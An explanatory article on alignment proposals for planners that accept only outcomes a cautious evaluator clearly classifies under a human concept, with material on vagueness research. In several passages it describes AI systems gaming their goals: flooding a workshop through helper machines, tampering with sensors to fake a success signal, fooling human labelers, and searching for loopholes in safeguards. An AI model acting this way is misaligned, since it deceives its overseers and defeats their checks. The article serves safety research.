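# Optimizers that steer toward situations where human concepts clearly apply

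## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. One difficulty is that a system that searches a great many possible results for the best-scoring one may find something its designers never imagined, for which its scores may be worthless. One proposal for reducing this danger is to give the system a cautious classifier, a program that sorts results into categories. The classifier approves a result only if some human concept, such as "safe to eat", clearly covers it, and returns "cannot say" for doubtful results. The search may choose only among the approved results. The proposal took shape between about 2015 and 2019 in essays and online discussions, many of them by researchers at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of alignment.

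### The burrito problem

Suppose a user wants a real, safe-to-eat burrito from a very capable AI system, and explains this by showing the system a few burritos and a few things that are not burritos. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the burrito problem in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of alignment problems. Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, online by July 2015, also uses a burrito example, in which the machine is a factory that places single atoms. A reader commented under Taylor's post that the task is hard because, of all the atomic arrangements closer to one sample burrito than any other sample is, the vast majority would poison a human and some would contain self-replicating machines.

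The proposed design has two parts. The planner searches over plans or outputs for one that scores well. The evaluator judges whether an outcome falls under the concept, here "safe burrito", and returns yes, no or "cannot say". A "cannot say" is an abstention. Write X for the set of outcomes the planner can bring about, v(x) for the evaluator's verdict on an outcome x, and u(x) for a score that covers whatever else the user wants, such as a low price or a short wait. The outcomes with v(x) = yes form the acceptance region, A. The planner picks

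x* = argmax u(x), over all x in A,

which is to say the highest-scoring outcome among those with a yes.

The concept has a clear core, C, which contains the cases to which competent users apply it without doubt or dispute, such as a bean burrito from a decent kitchen. A burrito served in a bowl without a tortilla is a borderline case, to which the concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Any outcome inside A but outside C is a false acceptance. The evaluator can miss most of C, since the user needs only one burrito, but a single false acceptance among a billion good burritos ruins the result if it has the highest score. The number of false acceptances is a poor guide to the harm they do, since even a thousand do no damage if they all score badly.

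One reason to expect odd outcomes near the top of the ranking is that, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed, a system maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features it ignores to extreme values. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with an AI that is tasked with filling a cauldron with water and floods the workshop because more water scores higher. When its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays under the limit by building helper machines, which flood the workshop. When they switch to a pass-or-fail score, with a pass at four buckets, it still builds the helpers, because they raise the probability of a pass from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. This matters for the present proposal because a yes-or-no verdict from an evaluator does not by itself prevent extreme plans if the planner can still gain by making a yes more certain.

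The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. Once someone optimizes a measure, it stops being a good guide to what it was supposed to measure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers per line of code, which made lines of code an even worse sign of productivity. Yudkowsky's "curse" combines this law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-scored option to have a score that is too high.

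### Three ways to treat "cannot say"

The formula above forbids every outcome on which the evaluator abstains. A designer could instead penalize such outcomes by subtracting a fixed penalty p from u(x) whenever v(x) is "cannot say". Suppose a kitchen burrito scores 10, and a burrito that a new machine assembles molecule by molecule scores 14 because it is quicker, but the evaluator abstains on the second. The planner cooks if p = 5 and builds the machine if p = 3. A penalty larger than the range of u works like a ban as long as at least one outcome gets a "yes". If none does, a ban leaves the planner with no options, while a penalty still lets it choose the highest-scoring outcome on which the evaluator abstains.

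Alternatively, the system could ask a person and use their answer in place of the missing verdict. This takes time and attention, so a designer has to decide how often to do it, and the person may not be able to tell a safe molecular burrito from a deadly one either. All three treatments appear in the early writings, sometimes in the same text, and they protect against different things. A ban relies only on the evaluator, a penalty also relies on nobody having underestimated how attractive a doubtful outcome can look, and asking relies on the person.

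None of them addresses outcomes that the evaluator wrongly accepts. For those, the key factor is the shape of the acceptance region, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's contribution.

### Conservative concepts

Yudkowsky starts with a guessing game in which someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it includes infinitely many numbers that look nothing like the examples, such as −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes only nine numbers. "All primes between 3 and 19" includes seven. The list "3, 5, 13 and 19" includes only four, but it isn't a rule. Yudkowsky calls a concept conservative if its boundary is simple and classifies as few things as possible as positive.

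Simplicity and narrowness conflict, and each is needed to limit the other. Simplicity alone gives the odd numbers, while narrowness alone gives only the list of examples. A planner with a concept that narrow could never make a sixth burrito after seeing five, since no new burrito matches an old one molecule for molecule. The balance between the two depends on what counts as simple. One reader objected, under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, that with so few examples the rule about primes may be no simpler than the list, because the learner first needs the definition of a prime. The same will hold for burritos, because a learner that already has a compact notion of "food" can draw a boundary that a learner with only chemistry cannot.

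Yudkowsky argues that a narrow boundary helps because the designers don't have to foresee every danger. A learner that looks for the simplest boundary may not exclude poison unless someone has shown it a poisoned burrito marked as a bad example. If the designers show it one with botulinum toxin, it may still accept ricin, and if they add ricin, it may still accept radioactive iodine-131. With a conservative concept, the designers show it good burritos, which contain none of these things, and the narrow boundary excludes even the poisons that nobody listed.

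Yudkowsky tests the idea on Bill Hibbard's early proposal to train AI systems to recognise smiling humans and then give the systems the goal of making people smile. He had replied to Hibbard that a powerful enough system would fill all available matter with microscopic smiley faces, because far more of them fit into the same space. A conservative concept of a smile might include only smiles on actual human heads whose owners feel pleasure. A planner using that concept could still reach its goal by giving people heroin. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and claims only that the heroin outcome is closer to the intended one than the microscopic faces are. He offers conservatism as one of several components of an AI that carries out limited tasks, and he does not seem to claim more for it in the smile example.

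### A boundary around things, not pictures

Two burritos can produce identical camera images even though only one contains botulinum, so any boundary around images that includes the safe burrito also includes the poisonous one, however narrow the boundary is. Yudkowsky therefore wants the learner to draw its boundary around the objects in the world that, according to its own model, caused its sensory data.

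A robotics experiment shows what can happen without such steering. A contributor to the discussion on Arbital relays the case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team demonstrated a task, apparently putting a block into a slot, trained a robot to recognise success, and then trained it to reach states it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The team seems to have fixed the problem by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints, but a more capable planner might produce misleading readings from the cameras and joint sensors together.

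In the 2016 research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers tried to describe a more general fix. They imagine a system whose task is to put a sandwich in a room. They take one state of the world, G, in which a sandwich is certainly there, and a function φ that compresses any state S into a short list of numbers. The system scores S by how close φ(S) is to φ(G). State A has a real sandwich, while state B has a printed photograph in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale and a deceived human pressing the "success" button. The immediate observations are the same in both states. But moving the camera would reveal that the photograph in B is paper, so a φ chosen to predict later observations as well as present ones should distinguish A from B.

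This approach fails for a third state, C, in which the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual world that will forever supply exactly the observations a real sandwich would. Nothing the system could observe from then on distinguishes C from A. Taylor and colleagues suggest taking into account the moments before C as well. Just before the system plugs itself in, it could still turn round and find an empty table, so φ gives that moment a value far from A's. If the designers also require φ to change only slowly from one moment to the next, it cannot jump to A's value, and C stays far from A. Taylor and colleagues present this as a direction worth exploring, and offer no formal version or experiment. The discussion of evaluators below assumes either that some such solution works or that the evaluator sees enough of the world that the difference between objects and appearances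 doesn't matter.

### Is this just a classifier that avoids false positives?

Readers of Yudkowsky's article soon asked whether he had given a new name to an old technique. A false positive is a case that a classifier wrongly accepts, and engineers have long known how to make classifiers that accept less readily. One commenter on Arbital wrote the suggestion out as a quantity for the learner to minimize:

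100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity of the rule).

Here a wrong yes costs a hundred times as much as a wrong no, and λ sets how strongly the learner prefers simple rules.

Yudkowsky mildly objected that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out how this one does it. He added that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, in which case the learner lacks the information to work out what they meant. His objection has force because a learner can compute a false positive rate only from labelled examples. If no labelled burrito contains ricin, a rule that admits ricin and a rule that excludes it have the same false positive rate, and raising the factor from 100 to a million changes nothing. The two rules differ in how much they admit among unlabelled things, and the formula has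 no term for that. The commenter conceded something close to this by adding that, if conservative concepts differ at all from ordinary cautious classification, the difference must lie in detecting ambiguity.

A discussion under the companion article on open subproblems raised a subtler alternative. The AI could hold a probability distribution over what the word "burrito" might mean, then make the thing that is most probably a burrito. The reply was that this may still push the planner to an extreme. If the bad examples were stale and the good ones fresh, the AI might be most certain about a burrito with no trace of staleness, or one even further in that direction than any real burrito. Worse, the AI might learn to model the people who label the examples, then produce a strange object whose appearance makes them suddenly certain that it is a burrito. The object most likely to be labelled a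 burrito need not be the one most like the examples.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted, for a different reason, that any of this needed separate work. Christiano (2016) thinks it hopeless to expect an AI to extend the word "burrito" to new cases as its designers would have wished. But if "burrito" means whatever some actual checking procedure would identify as one, given enough time, the AI can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" by itself, because producing definite burritos earns it a high reward. Ordinary training would then produce caution. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a rating machine that nobody could seize and that would catch poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano replied that designers need to run the checker on perhaps one percent of cases, so it can use fifty times the resources of the burrito maker and might well be the stronger of the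 two. He called finding a strategy by which the checker reliably wins the biggest open problem for his approach.

So Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Christiano expected ordinary learning to produce the narrow boundary, given a checker that the planner could not fool. Yudkowsky wanted the narrow boundary because he did not expect to have such a checker.

### Conservative planning

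An unsafe process can still produce a safe burrito. Yudkowsky's companion idea, conservative planning, applies the same preference for the familiar to the methods a planner uses. Other things being equal, the planner should make a burrito the usual way, by buying ingredients and cooking them, rather than by building molecular machinery. In another of his examples, an AI watches human players run around inside a computer game and then has to design a character that moves a box across a room. A conservative plan keeps the character on the ground, as the players did, even though the AI could let it fly.

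The proposal aims to catch mistakes elsewhere in the system. Suppose the designers have told an AI to paint cars pink while disturbing the world as little as possible, but a gap in their definition of "disturbing" allows a plan to turn everything within reach into pink cars. That plan would need steps like taking stars apart for material. No approved plan has ever contained such a step, so the plan would not go ahead automatically.

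An unfamiliar step is sometimes the best one. Yudkowsky allows that molecular assembly might have fewer side effects than any kitchen method, in which case the planner could flag the step and show it to the user. He treats "make a plan with few or no unfamiliar steps" and "make a plan, then report the unfamiliar steps" as two separate research problems. The first is like marking down doubtful burritos and the second is like asking a person about them, but both apply to the steps that lead to the burrito.

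### From narrow boundaries to an evaluator that abstains

Under Yudkowsky's definition, a conservative concept could be an ordinary yes-or-no boundary, drawn tightly, with no third option to abstain. The link to abstention comes from the 2016 research agenda, which lists conservative concepts and ambiguity detection as two of its eight topics and then connects them.

Taylor and colleagues introduce conservative concepts with the example of an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and now has to make screwdrivers. The designers want fairly average ones. An AI with the simplest concept that fits the examples may make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap, while an AI with the narrowest concept may report that it cannot make any, because it accepts only the 10,000 it saw. Taylor and colleagues find problems with each of the obvious remedies. Training the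 classifier on deceptive examples requires people to correctly label many weird objects that are hard to judge, and the neural networks of the time could still be fooled by new examples afterwards. Training one network to imitate real screwdrivers while another tries to spot the imitations may demand too much, since a system may be far better at noticing small differences than at avoiding them. For example, if the AI lacks the exact shade of paint, every screwdriver it makes can be identified as an imitation.

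The agenda illustrates ambiguity with an old parable in which the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, and it had learned to measure brightness. The designers would want a classifier that detects the absence of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and queries a human about them. One such framework, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives a classification only when all of them agree. For a bright picture of an American tank, the hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" disagree, so the learner outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and a human supplies the label. This symbol corresponds to "cannot say" in the present proposal.

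The agenda briefly suggests that techniques for detecting ambiguity could also help with conservative concepts. In particular, designers could define the conservative concept as "the set of instances that are considered unambiguously positive". They would then not need a separate measure of tightness, because the acceptance region would contain only the cases that all the learner's plausible hypotheses classify as positive. Taylor and colleagues write that it is unclear whether concepts that are conservative in the intuitive sense, but neither the smallest nor the simplest possible, form a natural kind.

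Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* (2016) formalizes an evaluator that either answers or aborts, for example by asking a human. It also explains why an evaluator should sometimes abort. Statistical theory can bound a classifier's average error on new cases if they come from the same source as its training data. The bound does not hold for cases that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Taylor imagines a classifier that has learned moral judgments from ordinary moral problems and then has to decide whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces.

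Her solution compares two probabilities for each case x: how often it occurred in training, p_train(x), and how often the system expects it in use, p_test(x). The system uses the classifier's answer with probability

min{1, d × p_train(x) / p_test(x)}

and aborts otherwise. The number d sets how much risk the designers accept, and its best value depends on what an abort costs them. With d = 10, a case that is a thousand times likelier in use than in training gets an automatic answer only once in a hundred times. The rule minimizes the expected cost in the worst case, over all the patterns of error that are consistent with good average performance in training. Taylor lists its weak points, and one of them bears directly on planners: the analysis does not cover situations in which the system's own decisions affect which cases it meets next. A planner that looks for outcomes with a yes creates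 just such a situation. Her earlier post on burritos had approached the same difficulty from the planner's side, with a measure of how unnatural a way of making burritos is.

### Armstrong's rule for distant situations

The examples so far concern objects, but the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong extended the idea to whole situations, and to preferences as well as categories. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong (2019) observes that a strong preference comes with many connotations. People who condemn slavery, for example, assume that slaves suffer and would rather be free. Those assumptions don't hold for a race of beings made to enjoy serving, like the house elves in the Harry Potter books, so the preference against slavery gives no clear guidance. Freeing the beings would do them no good, and forcibly altering their minds to make them want freedom would conflict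 with other things people value.

Armstrong separates the question of what to do once such a race exists from the question of whether to create it. He finds the second question easier. He considers robots without consciousness better than willing conscious slaves, and meat from a vat better than livestock that wishes to be eaten. He draws a general rule from these cases that when the web of connotations around a strong preference breaks down in some situation, that situation should get an automatic penalty and, "initially at least", be treated as bad and worth avoiding.

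This qualification makes the rule a penalty rather than a ban, so other preferences, including people's preferences about how their own values should develop, can outweigh it. Armstrong gives the example of sexuality, where the older connotations already no longer go together and many people, on reflection, are content with the result. The penalty is decisive only when no other preference applies. He grants that it gives the system some status quo bias, which he considers justified.

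One reader thought the rule followed from a more basic one. A planner brings about whichever situation it rates highest, so if it rates a situation far too high, it creates that situation, whereas if it rates one far too low, it only misses an opportunity. Overestimates therefore do more harm, and the planner should guess low when in doubt. Armstrong said he would think about it, and when someone asked again four years later, he agreed. On this reading, the penalty needs no special theory of connotations. Any doubt about a value would justify lowering its estimate, and finding that a concept's usual connotations no longer occur together would be one reason for doubt among many.

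Armstrong's interest later moved to how an AI might extend a concept sensibly to new situations, much as physicists extended the concept of mass to special relativity. He discussed this in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP. A system that could extend concepts well would have less need to avoid situations where human concepts don't clearly apply.

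### The weakness Yudkowsky named

Yudkowsky hoped that conservatism would deal with several problems at once. A planner that stays near the middle of what people have already approved avoids both the edges and the parts of the space that nobody imagined. But he also saw that a safeguard on which everything else depends must have no loopholes, and that a strong planner will in effect be searching for them. The central notion of conservatism might be simple enough to have none. He also writes on Arbital that a fairly simple and narrow concept might still contain some dangerous instances, which enough optimization pressure would find.

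Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, had described a case of this kind, directed against Taylor's measure. Suppose a distant gamma-ray burst has raised carbon-14 levels throughout the food chain, and all the sample burritos date from that time. The system learns that burritos are slightly radioactive. By the time it makes its own, the radiation has faded, and no ordinary burrito matches the samples. A burrito full of tiny machines that filter out some of the ordinary carbon-12 does match them, and if scraps of tin foil had got into some of the samples, a little metal would not count against it. Taylor objected that the machines themselves would make the burrito very unnatural. Armstrong replied that they would make it unlikely but not impossible, and conceded that he might have chosen a better example. The story is contrived, but it still shows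 that heavy engineering can reproduce an accidental feature shared by the samples when ordinary cooking will not.

Yudkowsky suggests two further layers of protection. The first is to send every unfamiliar step or instance to the user before the system acts, which brings back the usual problems of relying on a user's judgment. The second is to define "conservative" so that it excludes suspicious coincidences. If exactly one of all the burritos that pass the test also has some special property that the planner was looking for, the test should reject that burrito as exceptional. He points out that any outcome a planner selects is special at least in having been selected, so a test that counted this as exceptional might reject everything.

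## Do human concepts have a clear core that an evaluator could recognise?

The proposal assumes that some outcomes indisputably fall under a concept, and that an evaluator can tell them from the rest. Experiments on how people sort things give decent evidence that such a core exists. Recognising it is harder, partly because "clear case" is itself vague, and partly because people are unreliable at saying when they are unsure about a category.

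### What people agree on

In the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of containers with handles, equal in height but different in width. People named the typical shapes consistently but often disagreed about shapes between a cup and a bowl (recounted in Misra and Rayz, 2021, *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*). The boundary also shifted with context. People kept "bowl" for fairly wide containers when given no context, but used it for narrower ones when Labov asked them to imagine mashed potatoes inside. An evaluator would therefore need to know what an object is for as well as what it looks like.

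In a larger study, *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), thirty Princeton students judged whether an item belonged to a category for 540 item-category pairs. They did this twice, some weeks apart, while 24 others rated how typical each item was. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers about typical members, such as a chair as furniture, and obvious non-members, such as a cucumber as furniture. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed and often changed their minds.

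Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these items. For 324 of them, about two-thirds, between 5 and 95 percent of answers were "yes". Nearly everyone accepted 120 of the remaining items and rejected the other 38. The list ranged from obvious members to absurd ones, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show how often people meet doubtful cases in daily life. The 120 accepted items are a large core for a planner that needs only one good outcome.

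Rated typicality alone accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in how often people said an item belonged to a category. But people counted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. An evaluator that measured only resemblance to good examples would place a whale too close to the core of "fish".

People also seem to be poor models for an evaluator that abstains. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) tested whether people answer more consistently over time when they can set doubtful items aside. In one comparison, some people could answer "clearly true", "unclear" or "clearly false", while others could answer only "true" or "false". The extra option made answers more consistent for factual knowledge but not for knowledge of concepts. Human labels of "clear" and "unclear" may therefore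 be about as noisy near the edge of a category as plain yes-or-no labels, in which case a designer would gain little there by training an evaluator on them.

### Three reasons why a case is unclear

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not obese by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a chart of weight for height, and each step may settle some of the doubt. Doubt that can be settled this way comes from missing evidence. If no possible inquiry could settle the question, the concept itself is vague in his case. Likewise, no experiment will find the smallest number of grains that makes a heap, and although a laboratory can test a burrito for botulinum, no test will settle whether a burrito served in a bowl is a burrito.

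A case can also be unclear because features that normally occur together no longer do. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Until then, "the same person" had always meant someone with the same body and the same memories, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine would have thought that going by the body and going by the memories fit past usage equally well. Hampton reports a similar experiment, in which participants were given a description of a creature whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved exactly like a horse. Only a third of them called it a zebra. The description left out nothing relevant, and the creature had entirely zebra ancestry and an entirely horse-like appearance, rather than being halfway along a scale between the two animals. Armstrong's automatic penalty for distant situations targets cases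 like this.

More data about a case removes only the doubt that comes from missing evidence. Where the concept is vague, people can still make a decision, as when a restaurant chain declares that a bowl counts as a burrito, but this changes the concept rather than revealing what it already covered. Where a case has only some of the features that usually occur together, more ordinary examples don't help either, because they have all of those features. A million striped zebras with zebra parents wouldn't settle the question about the horse-like one. Labels for the strange cases would help if people agreed on them, but the zebra experiment suggests that they often won't. The network that mistook brightness for tank type failed because of a gap in its training pictures, not in the concept. Anyone who knew tanks could have labelled a picture of a Soviet tank under a cloudy sky.

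After abstaining, an evaluator should choose its next step based on whether the concept is vague or evidence is missing. Another sensor reading is worth taking only if evidence is missing. But an evaluator that attributed every difficulty to vagueness would give up too early. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following its body down from the rib cage, even though this sounds like a question without an answer.

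According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borderline cases that can't be resolved are most likely among unfamiliar things, because people don't develop criteria for cases they have never needed to decide. A planner that searches far beyond ordinary outcomes should therefore encounter such cases at a higher rate than people do.

### The edge of the clear core is vague too

Suppose Curly is clearly bald and Moe is a clear borderline case. In *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?*, Bobzien adds a third man, Larry, who is on the border between the clearly bald and the borderline, and is therefore a borderline case of a borderline case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for any evaluator that uses a cut-off for clarity.

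Suppose the evaluator gives each burrito x a clarity score c(x) between 0 and 1 and accepts it if c(x) ≥ t. Suppose also that competent users agree that burritos scoring 0.95 or more are clear cases and that those scoring 0.85 or less are not, but disagree about the ones in between. With t = 0.90, the evaluator accepts the disputed burritos that score between 0.90 and 0.95. This might rarely matter for a shopper who picks at random. But if cheap ingredients raise the planner's score u(x) and lower c(x), the best accepted burrito has a clarity score of exactly 0.90, so the planner picks a disputed case every time.

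A safety margin would work if everyone agreed that cases above 0.95 were clear. With t = 0.97, the planner would then pick a burrito at 0.97, which everyone would call clear. But people who disagree about where the clear cases begin will also disagree about where the agreement begins, so 0.95 isn't a sharp boundary either. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury described how this continues. A first division gives three groups (clear cases, borderline cases and clear non-cases), doubts about the two dividing lines turn three groups into five, and doubts about the new lines turn five into nine.

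A margin moves the line without finding the true edge of the core, but the planner can use any line inside the region that nobody doubts. Coverage falls because the evaluator rejects some perfectly good burritos. To that extent, a margin solves the problem that higher-order vagueness poses, but it cannot fix a wrong score. If c(x) is too high by 0.2 for some odd class of burritos, a margin of 0.02 gives no protection. A case that has only some of the features that usually occur together may also score 0.99 because the evaluator measures the wrong feature.

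An evaluator can also demand too much clarity. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that someone can know that an n-day-old human is a child only if an (n + 1)-day-old is one too, since otherwise the belief is right by luck. By the same principle, knowing that one knows this requires also knowing that an (n + 1)-day-old is a child, which requires that an (n + 2)-day-old is one. Each further level of knowledge adds another day. Because childhood ends, after enough levels not even a newborn qualifies. An evaluator that insisted on clarity at every level would therefore accept nothing.

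Whether the core shrinks in this way depends on the kind of clarity. Bobzien examines the principle CA → CCA, "if it is clear that A, then it is clear that it is clear that A". The principle holds for what she calls self-revealing clarity, where any hint of doubt at a higher level makes the case borderline. It fails for concealable clarity, where something can be clear even though it is unclear whether it is. She argues that both notions are coherent and compatible with higher-order vagueness. A designer would prefer self-revealing clarity, because the extra levels then don't shrink the core. Concealable clarity would do little harm, though, since an evaluator would miss some clear cases but wouldn't accept more false ones.

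### Are there clear borderline cases?

The example of Curly, Moe and Larry assumed that Moe is a clear borderline case. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that this assumption mixes up two uses of "borderline". Someone who sorts colour patches into boxes may add a third box for patches between blue and green. That box is a category like the others, with its own typical members and edges. Someone else may look at a patch and say "I can't tell whether this is blue". This speaker is reporting a failure to classify the patch and hasn't put it in a new category.

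Bobzien thinks the ever-growing hierarchy of groups gets much of its appeal from treating that failure as a third category. She defends an alternative she calls columnar, in which every borderline case is also a borderline case of being borderline, and so on through all the levels, so there are no clear borderline cases. Diana Raffman's experiments found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which offers some support for the related view that nobody has to call a case borderline. Opponents reply that a pupil who recognises no borderline cases of "noonish" hasn't learned what "-ish" means.

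The dispute affects how an evaluator should learn to abstain. If some cases are clearly borderline, designers can collect examples of them and train "cannot say" as a third category. If Bobzien is right, no example would securely belong in that collection, which would fit the finding that an "unclear" option did not make people's answers about concepts more consistent. Designers would then do better to train the evaluator on clear cases and have it abstain when neither "yes" nor "no" is warranted.

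### What three accounts of vagueness imply for abstention

According to epistemicism, every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Childhood has a last day, but its date depends on how a great many speakers use the word, and Williamson compares finding it to long-range weather forecasting. On this view a doubtful burrito either is a burrito or isn't, and an evaluator's abstention reflects ignorance of which it is. The planner could then reasonably treat the doubtful case as a gamble. If the evaluator gives the molecular burrito an 80 percent chance of being a burrito, and success scores 14 and failure zero, the expected score is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, more than the 10 points for the kitchen burrito. The gamble looks sensible only because failure scores zero, and a poisonous failure should score far less.

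Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, connect epistemicism with the hope that AI systems can learn people's preferences from their behaviour, because on this view more information may help reveal where a boundary lies. Williamson's version supports that hope less than they suggest. If nobody can locate the boundary even in principle, better data would narrow the doubtful region but not eliminate it.

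Supervaluationism denies that there is one hidden boundary. A vague word has many admissible sharpenings, and a statement is true if it comes out true on all of them. The acceptance region is then the set of outcomes that every admissible sharpening accepts:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ∩ …

This has the same form as the rule of abstaining unless all hypotheses agree. But new data can eliminate a learner's hypotheses, which are rival guesses at one answer, while it cannot eliminate any admissible sharpenings, because all are equally good.

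Supervaluationism can also lead a planner to accept a situation that contains no clear case of the concept. Suppose the only admissible sharpenings of "burrito" are "filling rolled in something" and "filling served on a tortilla". A tray holds one filling rolled in a lettuce leaf and another heaped on a flat tortilla. The statement "at least one of these is a burrito" is true on both sharpenings, although neither item is a burrito on both. An evaluator that relied on that statement would approve the tray, so it has to judge each item separately. "Admissible" is itself vague, so higher-order vagueness also returns.

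Degree theories let a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates one way to get such values, which is to let the threshold for "tall" vary around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 190 centimetres then exceeds the threshold in about 97.7 percent of draws and a man of 195 in about 99.9 percent, but no height reaches 100 percent. The evaluator therefore still needs a cut-off. Sainsbury also objects that degree theories replace one artificially sharp line with infinitely many.

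The usual rule for "and" in these theories, which gives a combined statement the value of its weakest part, is also suspect. If a plan must meet ten conditions and meets each to degree 0.9, the whole plan gets 0.9. But if the conditions are independent and each holds with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten hold is only about 0.35. An evaluator that used the degree rule when the doubts were about missing evidence would therefore accept plans with many small risks.

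All three accounts count a bean burrito from a decent kitchen as a clear case, so a designer who bans every outcome outside the core hardly needs to choose between the accounts. They do need to choose if they penalise doubtful outcomes instead, because the size of the penalty should depend on whether such an outcome is a risk of failure, a case the language leaves undecided, or a partial success.

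### Hart's core and penumbra

In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) describes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that words have a settled core of meaning and a surrounding penumbra, where their application is open to dispute. Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is in the core, so an official just applies the rule and keeps it out. Bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers are harder cases, where the official has to use discretion and consider, for example, whether the council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents.

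Some of the best-known examples in this debate do not fit that division well, such as a military truck that someone wants to mount in the park as a memorial, or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim. Both are clearly vehicles, but it is unclear whether the rule should keep them out. A case can thus lie in the core of a word while its relation to the purpose of the rule is unclear. For a planner, this gap can also let in outcomes that its designers don't want. A person smiling because of heroin is clearly smiling, so an evaluator that stays in the core of the word "smile" accepts this outcome without misapplying the word. Designers therefore have to choose a concept whose core contains only things they want.

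Courts also shrink the penumbra over time. Each decision in a disputed case guides later ones, and the precedents gradually establish which readings are permissible. Data can reduce vagueness only when they consist of decisions like these. An evaluator could store human rulings and use them in the same way, though they would help most with cases close to those already decided. Caputo suggests that language models could generate concrete cases for people to judge, but he worries that they would mostly produce examples near the core, where rulings are least needed.

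### Measuring the ambiguity of written rules

AI developers now train language models partly on written principles, often called a constitution, and researchers have begun to measure how far these principles determine what a model should do. Much of this work covers both ambiguity and vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which one they mean. Each meaning also has vague cases, which are harder for the speaker to settle.

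He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. They measured disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y. With five judges and logarithms to base 2, a unanimous verdict gives 0, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. One of the five most disputed rules asked for "caution and conservative judgment", which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get a cautious evaluator by telling a model to be cautious. Instructions on how to interpret the rules generally reduced the disagreement,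 but judges who agree can still agree on a bad reading.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, also define ambiguity through disagreement over concrete cases. Each rater says whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and the two answers combine into a number from 0 to 1. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

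d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

The measure is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the average is one half. The average can be one half because every rater is undecided or because half of them are sure of "yes" and the other half of "no", and the measure can separate these two components. Separating them is useful because earlier research that Dong and colleagues review found that more context helps undecided individuals, while discussion helps people who disagree with each other. That research also found that disagreement about many sentences persists however many judgments researchers collect.

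To test the measure, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies on campus speech and had 30 people judge each one against 20 real controversies. Scores from raters simulated by a language model had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. That correlation is moderate and comes from a single subject area, but asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse. On a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings came out almost in reverse order. Dong and colleagues built that set to expose this weakness, and they do not claim that their own method would work on a set designed to defeat it. Still, the result favours an evaluator that polls several judges about the case at hand over one that asks a single judge whether the concept is clear.

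The method of combining verdicts also matters. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) keep the principles fixed and compare ways of turning them into a decision, such as a majority vote among the principles or a language model that reads the whole text. Dong and colleagues report that these methods agreed only 73 percent of the time. Clifford and colleagues treat such disagreement as a measure of how much the written text leaves open, without assuming that any method is wrong.

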